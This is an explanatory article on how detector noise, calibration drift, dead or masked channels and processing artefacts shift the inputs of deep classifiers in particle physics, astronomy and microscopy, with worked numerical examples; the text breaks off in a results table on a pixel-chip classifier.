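# How sensor and detector artefacts affect deep classifiers in scientific imaging

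## What is distribution shift, and how does an instrument cause it?

Deep neural networks now classify images from particle detectors, telescopes, electron microscopes and medical scanners. A network learns from examples and usually does well on new images of the same kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network learned from and the images it classifies in use. In science, the instrument often causes this shift. Sensors are noisy, they age, and some of their pixels fail. These problems leave artefacts, which are features of an image that come from the instrument or its processing rather than from the object being observed.

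### A telescope on La Palma

When a gamma ray or a cosmic ray hits the upper atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles that gives off a few nanoseconds of faint blue Cherenkov light. LST-1, a 23-metre telescope on La Palma, takes pictures of these flashes. Astronomers want to study the gamma rays, but most flashes come from protons and heavier nuclei, and the analysis has to discard those flashes. Real flashes have no labels showing which particle caused them, as *First Full-Event Reconstruction from Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescope Real Data* (2021) explains, so the neural networks that classify them are trained on simulated flashes.

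François, Talpaert and Vuillaume (2025), in *To clean or not to clean?*, used such simulations to test how much of a frame a network needs. Most pixels hold only night-sky light and noise, and the usual analysis blanks them. The network did as well with every pixel as with 88% of them blanked by a loose selection. A strict selection, which blanked 98%, made it clearly worse, especially for the faint showers below 100 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy).

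Grolleron, Plard and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy*, trained one network for each of three levels of pixel blanking and ran them on about six hours of real observations of the Crab Nebula, a bright and steady gamma-ray source. The network with the loose pixel selection performed best, with a threefold gain in sensitivity at 80 GeV. The all-pixel network had matched it in simulations, but on the real data it did no better than the strictly cleaned one. Grolleron and colleagues attribute this to the noise-dominated pixels, which make up most of the frame and which the simulation reproduces poorly. That explanation is an inference, but it fits their other finding that simulation and data differ more as more pixels are kept.

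The network also receives the arrival time of the light in each pixel, and the simulated times had a different centre and spread from the real ones. The absolute value of the arrival time depends on the data-acquisition system and carries no physical information, so the team switched to relative times. They then clipped these to between 4 and 25 nanoseconds and blurred them at random during training.

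### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a function that takes an image *x* and returns a label *y*, such as "gamma ray" or "proton", usually by computing a score for each class. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, and *End-to-end analysis using image classification* (Aurisano and Whitehead, 2022) describes how they work. The network slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image's array of pixel values. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new array, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. Later layers do the same to the feature maps, often with pooling in between, which typically keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A last layer turns the final maps into scores.

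Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the scores come closer to the known labels of a training set. The classifier's performance is then measured on a test set that was not used in training. In particle physics and gamma-ray astronomy, both sets usually come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program uses random numbers to imitate the particles and the detector, event by event. The program chooses the particle, so the true label of every simulated image is known. But the simulated test set has the same faults as the simulated training set, so a good score on it is no evidence that the classifier will work on images from the real detector.

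Accuracy, the share of images that get the right label, is a poor measure when one class is rare. Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky*, searched images from the Euclid space telescope for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs. There were about 2,200 non-lenses for every lens. A program that always answered "not a lens" would be 99.95% accurate. Physicists therefore report two other numbers. Efficiency is the share of true signals that the selection keeps (astronomers say completeness, computer scientists recall). Purity is the share of the selected images that really are signals (elsewhere, precision). They are linked by

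purity = efficiency / (efficiency + *R* × false-positive rate),

where *R* is the number of background images per signal image and the false-positive rate is the share of background that slips through. With *R* = 2,200, a network that keeps 90% of the lenses and lets through only 1% of the rest has a purity of 4%.

### From the object to the array of numbers

An image passes through several stages before it reaches a network, and each can add artefacts. Parsons, Mitchell and Ohm (2022), in *Investigations of the Systematic Uncertainties in Convolutional Neural Network Based Analysis*, illustrate the early stages with a toy Cherenkov telescope. Its mirror reflects 80% of the light and its sensors register 20% of what reaches them, so 16 of every 100 photons are detected. The toy telescope then blurs the image, scatters each signal at random to mimic the sensor's limited resolution, and adds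 background noise to every pixel.

The *physical signal* arises when the object emits or absorbs light, or when a particle knocks electrons loose from atoms. The number of photons or electrons is finite, so it fluctuates from one event to the next even if nothing else changes. Unwanted signal also enters at this stage, such as moonlight and starlight in a telescope.

*Optics or drift.* Mirrors and lenses blur the image, often more towards the edge, and dirty or ageing surfaces dim it. A time projection chamber has no lens. Particles passing through its liquid or gas free electrons, which drift to a readout plane and form an image of the particles' tracks. Impurities capture some of the electrons on the way and the rest spread out, so a track far from the plane looks fainter and wider than a near one.

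A sensor, such as a photomultiplier, camera pixel or wire, converts what reaches it into an electrical signal. Its gain, the size of the output for a given input, differs between channels and changes with age. A dead channel records nothing, and a hot channel records a signal even without input. Some faults are brief. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021) mentions cosmic rays that alter a single pixel. A safety switch can also turn off telescope pixels exposed to a bright star.

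*Electronics and digitisation.* Amplifiers add noise, and neighbouring channels may share it or leak signal into each other. Clocks can be offset. The analogue-to-digital converter then rounds each value to a whole step and cuts off anything above its maximum.

During calibration, software converts the recorded numbers into physical units. For a Cherenkov camera the unit is the photoelectron, which is proportional to the number of photons detected (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026, *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*). If the conversion factors are out of date, the whole image is too bright or too dim. When this error develops gradually, it is called calibration drift. The effect can be large. *A Deep Neural Network for Pixel-Level Electromagnetic Particle Identification* (2018) reports that in MicroBooNE, a liquid-argon time projection chamber,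 the typical peak pixel value differed by 20% to 30% between real and simulated images before any calibration.

Finally, software corrects the image or improves its appearance. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) lists black-level correction, white balance, sharpening and denoising among the steps in an ordinary optical pipeline. Two laboratories with the same microscope can produce different images because their software differs. Processing also changes the noise. Errors in separate pixels are independent in raw data, but sharpening and denoising mix neighbouring pixels, so their errors become correlated. Adding random noise to a finished image may therefore simulate a noisy sensor poorly.

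A simulation has to imitate each of these stages, and small errors accumulate, as *J-PAS* (2026) notes for sky surveys. Some errors can matter more than others. For LST-1, *Deep unsupervised domain adaptation applied to the Cherenkov Telescope Array Large-Sized Telescope* (Dellaiera, Plard and colleagues, 2024) lists stars in the field of view, weather, mirror reflectivity and calibration as possible mismatches, and concludes that the level of night-sky light is most probably the biggest.

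### Shift as a change in p(x,y)

The joint distribution *p(x,y)* describes how often image *x* occurs together with label *y*. Distribution shift means that *p(x,y)* differs between training and use. A network can easily detect differences that are too subtle for the eye. In *Application of Deep Learning methods to analysis of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2018), a network learned to tell simulated proton images from real telescope images with 99.5% accuracy. This proves that the images shifted, but not which feature the network used or whether that feature would affect a network trained for a different task.

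Changes in the instrument and in the objects both alter *p(x,y)*. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate them by adding a third variable *z*, the true anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. Acquisition shift is a change in *p(x|z)*, in which the same body gives a different image because the scanner or its settings changed. Population shift is a change in the mix of people scanned, and prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is. These shifts often occur together. In one of their examples, a research group trains a model on high-field scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic then uses it on a lower-field scanner and a wider range of ages.

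The Euclid search shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a distribution shift. A network trained on simulated lenses recovered up to 92% of further simulated lenses with no false positives, but on real images it reached 50% completeness at 24% purity. The simulations were made by adding artificial arcs to real Euclid images, so much of the camera's noise was already realistic. The arcs, the choice of host galaxies and the non-lenses all differed from what the survey contains, and the label also had a different meaning because experts picked the real lenses by eye. The drop in performance therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to the instrument.

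Unlabelled data cannot always show whether the instrument or the quantity it measures has changed. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, describes a sensor that reads twice the quantity of interest plus noise. If the average reading rises from 0 to 2 and the sensor is stable, the average quantity has risen by 1. If the sensor has instead aged and now reads 2 too high, the quantity has not changed. The readings are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside knowledge about the sensor. Choi's task is to predict a number, but the same reasoning applies to classification.

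### Why an artefact need not be covariate shift

In covariate shift, the best-known special case, the distribution of the images, *p(x)*, changes while the probability of each label for a given image, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. If *p(y|x)* stays the same, the relationship between images and labels in the training data is still correct, and the only problem is that some kinds of image were rare or missing in training.

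Much of the literature classes instrument faults as this kind of shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does so for differences between scanners, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) does so for faulty pixels and Gaussian noise. This is reasonable for clear pictures of everyday things, since a dog is still recognisable under some noise. Scientific images are often faint and ambiguous, so we can't assume that their subject stays recognisable when the instrument is faulty.

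The simplest possible image is a single number. In this example, signal events give +1 on average and background events give −1, both are equally common, and the detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to classify everything above zero as signal. The detector then changes, but the events do not.

| Detector | Chance that a reading of 1 is signal | Accuracy of the old rule | Accuracy of the best new rule |
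|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| All readings 1 too high | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Noise doubled | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| Both | 50% | 67% | 69% |

The second column is *p(y|x)* for one image, and it differs from its training value for every altered detector. Noise makes a reading of 1 weaker evidence, which moves the probability towards even odds. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes more generally that the covariate shift assumption can fail once the inputs carry less information. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes the difference between simulated and real data as a shift in both the inputs and their relation to the labels.

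The kind of shift that dead channels cause depends on whether the network also receives a mask marking the missing values. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study data in which some values turn to zero at random, at different rates in training and in use. With the mask, *p(y|x)* stays the same and the problem reduces to covariate shift. Without it, *p(y|x)* can change, because a zero may come from a working channel with no signal or from a dead one, and the probability of each depends on how many channels are dead. In an extreme example from the paper, two inputs are identical, but one is nearly always missing in training and the other is nearly always missing in use. The model learns to rely on the input that later disappears, and its predictions end up no better than guessing the average.

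### Recoverable and unrecoverable loss

The table also separates two kinds of damage. Recoverable loss is the part of a fall in performance that retraining or recalibrating for the changed detector wins back. Unrecoverable loss is the part that remains after retraining, because the changed detector records less information. The offset alone costs 10 points of accuracy, all recoverable: move the threshold from 0 to 1 and the damage is gone. The extra noise costs 15 points and no threshold brings them back. With both faults the fall is 17 points, of which 2 are recoverable. (The same offset costs 10 points on the quiet detector and 2 on the noisy one, so losses from separate artefacts do not simply add up.)

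Training on images degraded in the same way as the test images removes the shift, but the information lost to the degradation is still missing from both sets. For image compression, *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (2020) states that there is no covariate shift when training and test images go through the same compression at the same rate.

Recoverable loss is harder to separate from permanent loss in real networks, because nobody knows the best possible rule and a badly retrained network can make recoverable loss look permanent. Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained a network to sort simulated galaxies by shape, using images with the noise expected after ten years of observations by the Rubin Observatory in Chile. The network was 72% accurate on these images and 43% accurate on the noisier images expected after one year. Domain adaptation, which used the noisier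 images without their labels, raised accuracy on them to 66%, so at least 23 of the 29 lost points were recoverable. But accuracy on the cleaner images also rose, to 82%, which leaves a gap of 16 points. Some of that gap is probably due to lost information, but finding out how much would require training on noisy images with labels.

### Why small shifts matter in science

Scientists often cannot check the network's predictions on real images, because correct labels are expensive or, for Cherenkov flashes, impossible to obtain. A fall in performance can therefore go unnoticed.

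The signal is also often rare. Even for the brightest gamma-ray sources, Pagliaro and La Barbera put the background at hundreds to thousands of cosmic-ray events per gamma ray. When the signal is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most detections false. On the real Euclid images, the purity of 24% at 50% completeness corresponds to a false-positive rate of only about 0.07%, which would be excellent in most commercial uses.

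The classifier's errors also affect the published brightness of a source. To measure brightness, astronomers count the gamma rays that pass the selection and divide by the acceptance, the fraction that should pass according to the simulation. In the toy telescope of Parsons and colleagues, setting 5% of the pixels to zero cut the acceptance by around 20%. Filling each dead pixel with the average of its four neighbours reduced the effect to a few percent. High noise changed the acceptance by up to 50%. These sizes are only indicative for a real telescope, but any overlooked loss of acceptance makes a source appear too faint, by about a fifth if the loss is 20%. Observing for longer would reduce the statistical error but would not correct this bias.

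## How do noise, calibration drift and defects change what the classifier computes?

One short equation describes most of what an instrument does to an image. For each pixel or wire,

recorded value = mask × (gain × blurred signal + offset + noise).

The signal *s* is the light or charge that a perfect instrument would measure. Blur *B* spreads part of it into neighbouring channels, and the gain *g*ᵢ converts what reaches channel *i* into recorded units. The offset *b*ᵢ is the channel's reading with no signal, and the noise *n*ᵢ is a random number that changes from one image to the next. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for a working channel and 0 for a dead one. Channel *i* therefore records *r*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ[*g*ᵢ(*Bs*)ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ].

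If every channel works and all have the same gain and offset, the sum that a convolutional kernel computes from these values is

gain × (sum for the clean, blurred image) + offset × (sum of the weights) + a random part.

An edge-finding kernel has positive and negative weights that sum to zero, so a uniform offset doesn't change its output. A kernel that measures brightness has mostly positive weights, so it passes the offset on to later layers. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in a kernel's output has standard deviation σ√(Σ*w*²), where *w* are the kernel's weights.

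The next step is usually nonlinear. The network adds a constant, set during training, and then replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). Suppose the constant is −5 and a feature in a clean image gives a sum of 6, so the output is 1. If the gain falls by 15%, the sum falls to 5.1 and the output to 0.1, a 90% drop. With a constant of zero, the output would have fallen by only 15%, so the effect of a fault depends on the network as well as the instrument.

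### Noise

If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √*N*. That is 10% of the signal for 100 photons and 1% for 10,000.

Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAdversaries*, applied this to simulated galaxy images with one year and ten years of exposure. The longer exposure collects ten times the light but only about 3.2 (√10) times the noise. They also subtracted the average brightness of the night sky, as astronomers do with real images. After subtraction, pixel values in empty parts of the image average zero but still fluctuate, with a variance equal to the original sky level.

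Electronics add noise of their own, even in the dark. Engineers often state it as an equivalent noise charge, the number of electrons that would produce a signal as large as the typical noise. Independent sources add in quadrature, which means that their squares add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Shekar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries*, added noise sources in quadrature for a small network designed to run inside the readout chip of a silicon pixel sensor. The network rejects low-momentum particles based on the shape of the charge they leave behind. The amplifier's baseline fluctuates by 12 electrons, thresholds vary between pixels by 50 to 60 electrons, and the equivalent noise charge is 55 electrons. If the threshold variation is taken as 55, the total is √(12² + 55² + 55²), or about 79 electrons, compared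 with 122 from plain addition. Eliminating the 12-electron source would lower the total by less than one electron, so only the larger sources are worth reducing.

The simulation redraws the threshold term for every image, along with the other terms in the sum, but the mismatch between pixels is largely a fixed property of a chip. A network trained on one chip could in principle learn the fixed pattern and compensate for it, which it cannot do with random noise.

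*Instrument Signature Removal and Calibration Products for the Rubin Legacy Survey* (Plazas Malagón, Waters and colleagues, 2024) gives the variance of each pixel in the Rubin Observatory's camera as the variance from photon noise plus the square of the read noise, which the electronics add during readout. Rounding to whole numbers adds much less noise. The Rubin software adds a random number between −0.5 and +0.5 to every digitised value to avoid a rounding bias, and the variance of that number is only 1/12 of a squared digitisation step.

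Noise centred on zero does not average out inside a network that uses ReLU, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. With zero bias, pure noise with standard deviation σ has an average of 0.4σ after a ReLU. Max pooling also raises the average, because the largest of four independent noise values is on average about one standard deviation above zero. The simpler of the two galaxy networks that Ćiprijanović and colleagues tested applies both operations after each of its three convolutional layers. Doubling the noise in an empty patch of sky therefore doubles the average output of such a layer there, and later layers receive a signal that resembles faint light.

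### Noise that channels share

Noise adds in quadrature only when its sources are independent. Channels on the same electronics board often pick up the same disturbance at the same moment, which physicists call coherent noise. If a kernel adds up nine pixels, each with noise of 10 units, the sum has noise of 30 units when the pixels' noise is independent and 90 units when all nine share the same noise.

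Coherent noise is well documented in liquid-argon time projection chambers. *Short-Baseline Near Detector (SBND)* (2026) reports that SBND, a neutrino detector at Fermilab, has coherent noise in groups of 32, 64 or 128 channels, with a peak near 25 kilohertz that probably comes from voltage regulators. *First search for sterile neutrino oscillation leading to νμ disappearance* (2026) reports groups of 64 channels at its sister detector, ICARUS. In MicroBooNE, Acciarri, Adams and colleagues traced the worst coherent noise to a regulator that supplied 192 channels (*Noise Characterization and Filtering in the MicroBooNE Liquid Argon TPC*, 2017).

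These detectors produce images with the wires along one axis and time along the other. A disturbance shared by a group of wires therefore appears as a stripe across them at one instant. A particle travelling parallel to the wire planes produces the same pattern, because all its charge arrives at once.

The usual remedy is to take the median over the group at each time step and subtract it from every channel. A track that crosses only a few of the wires hardly changes the median, so its signal survives. But a track parallel to the planes can cross all of them, in which case the median is mostly the track's own signal and subtracting it removes the track. Acciarri and colleagues therefore searched the median for anything well above the expected noise and excluded those stretches from the subtraction. *Ionization Electron Signal Processing in Single Phase LArTPCs I* (2018) found that the filter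 could still remove signal from such tracks, lowering the measured charge on the first wire plane by 10% to 20%.

For this reason, the SBND team has not committed to using the filter. SBND has less to gain from it than MicroBooNE had, because the noise on its main plane before any filtering is 388 electrons, about 2% above the minimum that the design allows.

Coherent noise also makes edge-finding kernels detect a false edge at the boundary between two boards. Neighbouring wires within a group carry the same disturbance, which cancels when the kernel takes their difference, but it does not cancel at the last wire of the group.

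### Blur, and the software that reverses it

In a time projection chamber, a drifting electron induces a current on several wires before it lands on one. Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors*, model this response out to ten wires on each side. Their software reverses it by deconvolution, which splits the recorded signal into frequency components, divides each by the detector's known response at that frequency, and recombines them. Where the response is close to zero, the division greatly amplifies the noise, so the software also uses a filter to suppress the worst-affected frequencies.

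The choice of filter depends on the noise. ICARUS has its amplifiers outside the cold vessel, with long cables, and is noisier than SBND. Its filter has to cut more tightly, and its processed pulses come out broader in time. So the same deposit of charge would look wider in one detector than in the other, partly because of a difference in noise. A network that learned the width of tracks from one detector would meet a changed blur in the other. (In electron microscopes, a transfer function plays the part of the detector response.)

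### Calibration drift

The simplest model of an ageing sensor multiplies each channel's true signal by a factor. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to a calorimeter, a detector that measures particle energy. Cell *i* records *A*ᵢ times the true energy, with *A*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Radiation damage, temperature and changes in the electronics can alter this factor. Calibration estimates *A*ᵢ and divides the recorded energy by it.

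Dividing by a perfect estimate of the gain restores the average signal, but it also amplifies any noise that entered after the loss. If a sensor loses half its signal and the amplifier behind it adds 80 electrons of noise, the corrected image has the right brightness but 160 electrons of noise. If the last amplifier in the chain weakens instead, signal and noise shrink together and calibration restores both, until the signal becomes so small that rounding matters. Whether calibration can fully undo a fall in gain therefore depends on where in the chain it happens.

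Acciarri and colleagues found 224 channels in MicroBooNE stuck at a gain of 4.7 millivolts per femtocoulomb instead of 14, probably because static electricity had damaged their control lines during installation. Software can scale the signals up by a factor of three, but this also scales up the noise from the later amplifier and the digitiser. These channels therefore remained usable but were noisier than the rest.

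The offset, or bias level, of a Rubin amplifier can drift too, so the software measures it in every image from extra readings taken after each row of pixels and subtracts the median. The software also corrects the gain, which shifts by about 0.06% per degree Celsius.

The SBND team calibrates its electronics by injecting known charges, which reduced the spread in gain between channels from about 1% to 0.24%. But the injected charge enters after the wires, so it cannot reveal a fault upstream of them. Cosmic-ray tracks showed that the measured charge was up to 15% too low in one quarter of the detector. The most likely explanation is that one wire plane there is about half a millimetre closer to its neighbour than the designed 3 millimetres. Raising a voltage reduced the problem on the second and third planes but not on the first.

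Charge loss in liquid argon is a gain error with a simple formula. Impurities capture drifting electrons at a constant rate, so after a drift time *t* the surviving charge is

*Q* = *Q*₀ exp(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the electron lifetime. In ICARUS the longest drift is 1.5 metres and takes about 1 millisecond. A lifetime of 5 milliseconds then costs 1 − exp(−1/5), or 18%, which is the maximum correction that *Experimental search for the LSND anomaly with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives for that lifetime. The detector's two halves now differ from each other, and both differ from the standard simulation.

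| Electron lifetime | Charge lost after 1 ms | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 12% | Measured in the west half of ICARUS |
| 5 ms | 18% | Nominal value in Abratenko and colleagues |
| 4 ms | 22% | Measured in the east half of ICARUS |
| 3 ms | 28% | Standard ICARUS simulation |
| 2.5 ms | 33% | Altered example image in Abratenko and colleagues |

Physicists measure the lifetime by plotting the charge of tracks against drift time and fitting an exponential. *The ArgoNeuT Detector in the NuMI Low-Energy beam line at Fermilab* (2012) explains that they have to repeat this because the purity of the argon changes as filters fill up. Correcting for the lost charge means dividing by the fraction that survives, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. The 2012 ICARUS paper gives a typical signal of 15,000 electrons and noise of 1,500, a ratio of 10. If a third of the charge is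 lost during the drift, the ratio falls to 6.7, and scaling the signal back up to 15,000 raises the noise to about 2,240. After correction, a far track has the right brightness but a noisier background than a near one.

Radiation damage in silicon is harder to describe with one factor. Damaged silicon traps some of the moving charge, which weakens the signal and changes its shape. The change in shape matters most for this classifier, because it judges momentum only from the shape and the particle's position on the sensor, and rescaling the pixels would not restore the shape. Trapped charge also induces small false signals, and Shekar and colleagues set every pixel below 400 electrons to zero to remove them. Leakage current raises the equivalent noise charge from 55 to 65 electrons, which raises the total noise from 79 to about 86.

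### Dead, hot and masked channels

About 862 of MicroBooNE's 8,256 channels, or 10%, did not work properly in its first year. Acciarri and colleagues attribute 304 of them to chips that failed to start in the cold, 96 to an installation error, and about 413 to wires in electrical contact with wires of another plane or with ground. SBND has only 80 faulty channels (0.7%), but 64 of those are in two blocks of 32 that share a circuit board with a short circuit. Dead channels often come in blocks because they share electronics. A gap of 32 wires is much worse for an image than 32 scattered gaps, because software can fill a single missing wire from its neighbours.

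A dead wire can also change the signals on working wires. A time projection chamber of this type has three wire planes, and the drifting electrons are supposed to pass the first two and land on the third. In MicroBooNE, some shorted wires in the first plane lost their voltage and began to collect electrons, so working wires behind them recorded too little. In another part of the detector, grounded wires in the third plane stopped collecting, and the wires in front collected the charge instead, which changed their pulses from two-sided to one-sided. A mask that is set to zero for the dead wires doesn't account for these changes in the working ones.

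Some faults are intermittent. During commissioning, 10% to 15% of the channels on MicroBooNE's first two planes went silent for part of the time and then recovered. The cause was probably moving liquid, which shook the wires by about a tenth of a millimetre. Changing an amplifier setting fixed most of the channels, and the rest improved after a faulty pump was replaced. A fixed list of dead channels would have been wrong for much of that period.

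Even when a fault is permanent, whether a pixel counts as defective depends on where the limit is set. In *The On-Sky Performance of the LSST Camera CCD Array*, MacBride, Roodman and colleagues (2026) call a pixel of the Rubin camera bright (hot) if it builds up too much charge in darkness, and dark if it responds too weakly to uniform light. The limit for a dark pixel was 20% below the median in laboratory tests and 10% below on the sky. A pixel 15% below the median therefore stays in the image as a small gain error under the laboratory limit, but under the on-sky limit the software masks it and fills the gap from its neighbours.

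Other defects last for a single image. A cosmic ray deposits charge in a few pixels, and readout or compression errors can corrupt a value. Ćiprijanović and colleagues represented all of these by changing one pixel per image. A search program tried many positions and values for that pixel and kept those that most increased the network's score for a wrong class. Real cosmic rays would rarely produce this worst case, so the test measures how fragile a network can be but doesn't estimate how often it will fail.

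Finally, several effects do not fit the equation, because they depend on the image itself. In the Rubin camera, charge already in a pixel pushes new charge aside, so bright stars look wider than faint ones. Charge that lags behind during readout leaves trails. Signals leak between amplifiers, and a very bright star can leave a ghost in the next exposure. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) lists 16 correction steps in a fixed order, and the order matters. For example, the signal of a hot column leaks into other amplifiers, and if the software does not remove this leakage before making its reference image of the offsets, the hot column leaves an imprint in every segment of the sensor.

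### A dead column, worked by hand

The effect of a dead column is easy to calculate for a 3 × 3 kernel in which each row is (−1, 0, 1). If all rows of the image are the same, the kernel's output at any column is three times the difference between the column to the right and the column to the left. The table gives one row of each image and the output below it.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
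|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Even light, column 4 dead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output | | 0 | −30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | |
| A real edge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | |

The dead column produces a false edge on each side, and these edges get stronger as the background light increases. ReLU sets the −30 to zero and keeps the 30. If max pooling then takes the largest value in the neighbourhood, the result is 30 for both the dead column and the real edge. Later layers would need the output of other kernels to tell them apart.

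Filling column 4 with the average of its neighbours gives 10 and removes both false edges. But if a narrow vertical streak lay in that column, neither filling nor retraining can recover it. If the background is zero, as it nearly is on a liquid-argon wire after baseline subtraction, a dead column creates an edge only where a track crosses it, splitting the track in two.

The effect of a bad pixel spreads with each convolutional layer. With 3 × 3 kernels, one bad pixel affects 9 values in the first layer's output, 25 in the second and 49 in the third, and pooling makes the effect spread faster.

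A gain error can produce false edges in the same way. Each Rubin sensor has 16 amplifiers, each reading out a segment of roughly 500 × 2,000 pixels. Without correction, even a uniformly lit image has steps between segments. Suppose the sky gives 1,000 electrons per pixel and two neighbouring amplifiers differ in gain by 1%. The step is 10 electrons, well below the photon noise of 32 in a single pixel. But summed along the full 2,000-pixel border, the difference is 20,000 electrons and the noise is only 2,000. A network that combines information over a large area could easily detect this step, even though a person looking at a few pixels would not notice it.

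### Why dividing by the image total helps only sometimes

A common precaution is to divide every pixel by the sum of all pixels before the image goes into the network. If the gain is the same everywhere, it cancels:

*gs*ᵢ / Σ*gs*ⱼ = *s*ᵢ / Σ*s*ⱼ.

If each channel has its own gain, the ratio is *g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*g*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, and the gains do not cancel. For example, four pixels with signals of 10, 20, 30 and 40 contribute 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total. A uniform 15% gain loss does not change these percentages. If only the last two pixels lose 15%, the total falls to 89.5 and the percentages become 11.2, 22.3, 28.5 and 38.0. Dividing by this smaller total leaves the faulty pixels 5% too low and makes the two healthy pixels 12% too high.

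The 15% loss in one quarter of SBND and the charge loss along the drift direction are both errors of this kind. With a lifetime of 2.5 milliseconds and charge spread evenly over a 1-millisecond drift, the average loss is 18%. Dividing by the total then leaves tracks near the wires 21% too bright and the farthest ones 19% too dim.

Abratenko and colleagues apply the two kinds of error separately to simulated SBND images. In one version, they multiply the whole image by a single random factor, which dividing by the image's total would undo exactly. In another, they multiply each pixel by its own independent factor. Neither version quite matches the effect of the misplaced wire plane, which causes a loss across a whole region. Such a loss does not average out along a track the way independent factors largely do.

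Dividing by the total has other drawbacks. It does not remove an offset, and it discards absolute brightness, which may help separate the classes. A single hot pixel can also inflate the total and dim every other pixel.

### From altered scores to wrong labels

All these changes reach the user through the classifier's final score. As an illustration, take the scores to be the readings of the earlier single-number example, with equally common signal and background centred on +1 and −1 and a standard deviation σ of 1. If an artefact shifts every score by δ and the threshold is *T*, then

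accuracy = ½[Φ((1 + δ − *T*)/σ) + Φ((1 − δ + *T*)/σ)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With no shift and a threshold of zero, both terms are Φ(1) and the accuracy is 84.1%.

In that example, the offset of +1 raises the share of signal kept to Φ(2), or 97.7%, but cuts the share of background rejected to Φ(0), or 50%. The average of the two is 73.9%. Setting the threshold to 1 cancels δ in both terms of the formula, which fully reverses the harm.

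Doubling σ instead lowers the accuracy to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. By the quadrature rule, adding a noise source 1.7 times as large as the old one is enough to double σ. Moving the threshold does not help, because the two curves still cross at zero. Averaging the scores of four exposures of the same object halves σ and brings the accuracy back to 84.1%, provided the noise is independent between exposures. Averaging does not reduce noise that all four share.

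If a loss of gain shrinks all scores by 15%, none changes sign, so accuracy at a threshold of zero does not change. But when the signal is rare, physicists set the threshold much higher to exclude background. At a threshold of 2, the share of signal events the classifier keeps falls by nearly half, from 15.9% to 8.8%. Testing accuracy at the zero threshold would not reveal this drop. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.7 recovers all the lost events.

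## How much performance is lost when a detector gets noisier, ages or loses pixels?

The direct way to measure the lost performance is to train a network on simulated images, change one setting of the simulated detector, and test the same network on the altered images. Retraining on those images then shows how much of the loss is recoverable. Shekar and colleagues did both for the silicon pixel chip described above. In *DeepAdversaries*, an older study of simulated galaxies, Ćiprijanović and colleagues completed only the first step, but they also searched each image for the one pixel that could do the most harm.

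### Damage and noise in a pixel chip

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. After the planned upgrade, the innermost pixel sensors will produce more data than the detector can send out. The *smartpixels* project therefore aims to have the chip itself discard data from particles with low transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam).

A magnetic field bends low-momentum particles more strongly, so they cross the sensor at a different angle and leave a differently shaped cluster of charge. The simulation records this charge in an array of 21 × 13 pixels. The network's inputs are 13 sums, one for each line of 21 pixels, and the particle's position on the sensor. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, three outputs and 2,307 trainable parameters. The three classes are high momentum, low momentum with positive charge, and low momentum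 with negative charge, because the field bends the two charges in opposite directions.

Shekar and colleagues trained this network on 2 million simulated particles and tested it on about 2 million more with a realistic spread of momenta. They repeated every training ten times with different random seeds. Their two main scores are signal efficiency, the share of particles above 2 GeV that the chip keeps, and data reduction, the share of all clusters that it discards, rightly or wrongly. The scores need to be read together, because a chip that discarded everything would reach a data reduction of 100%. For a new sensor with the shape planned for the upgraded CMS experiment, signal efficiency was 92% and data reduction was 30%.

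The table gives the changes in percentage points. The first entry covers two sensor shapes, and the rest are for the project's baseline sensor, which has smaller pixels than the CMS sensor.

| Change to the simulated sensor | With the original weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation damage | Efficiency about 30 to 60 lower | Efficiency within 7, data reduction within 2 |
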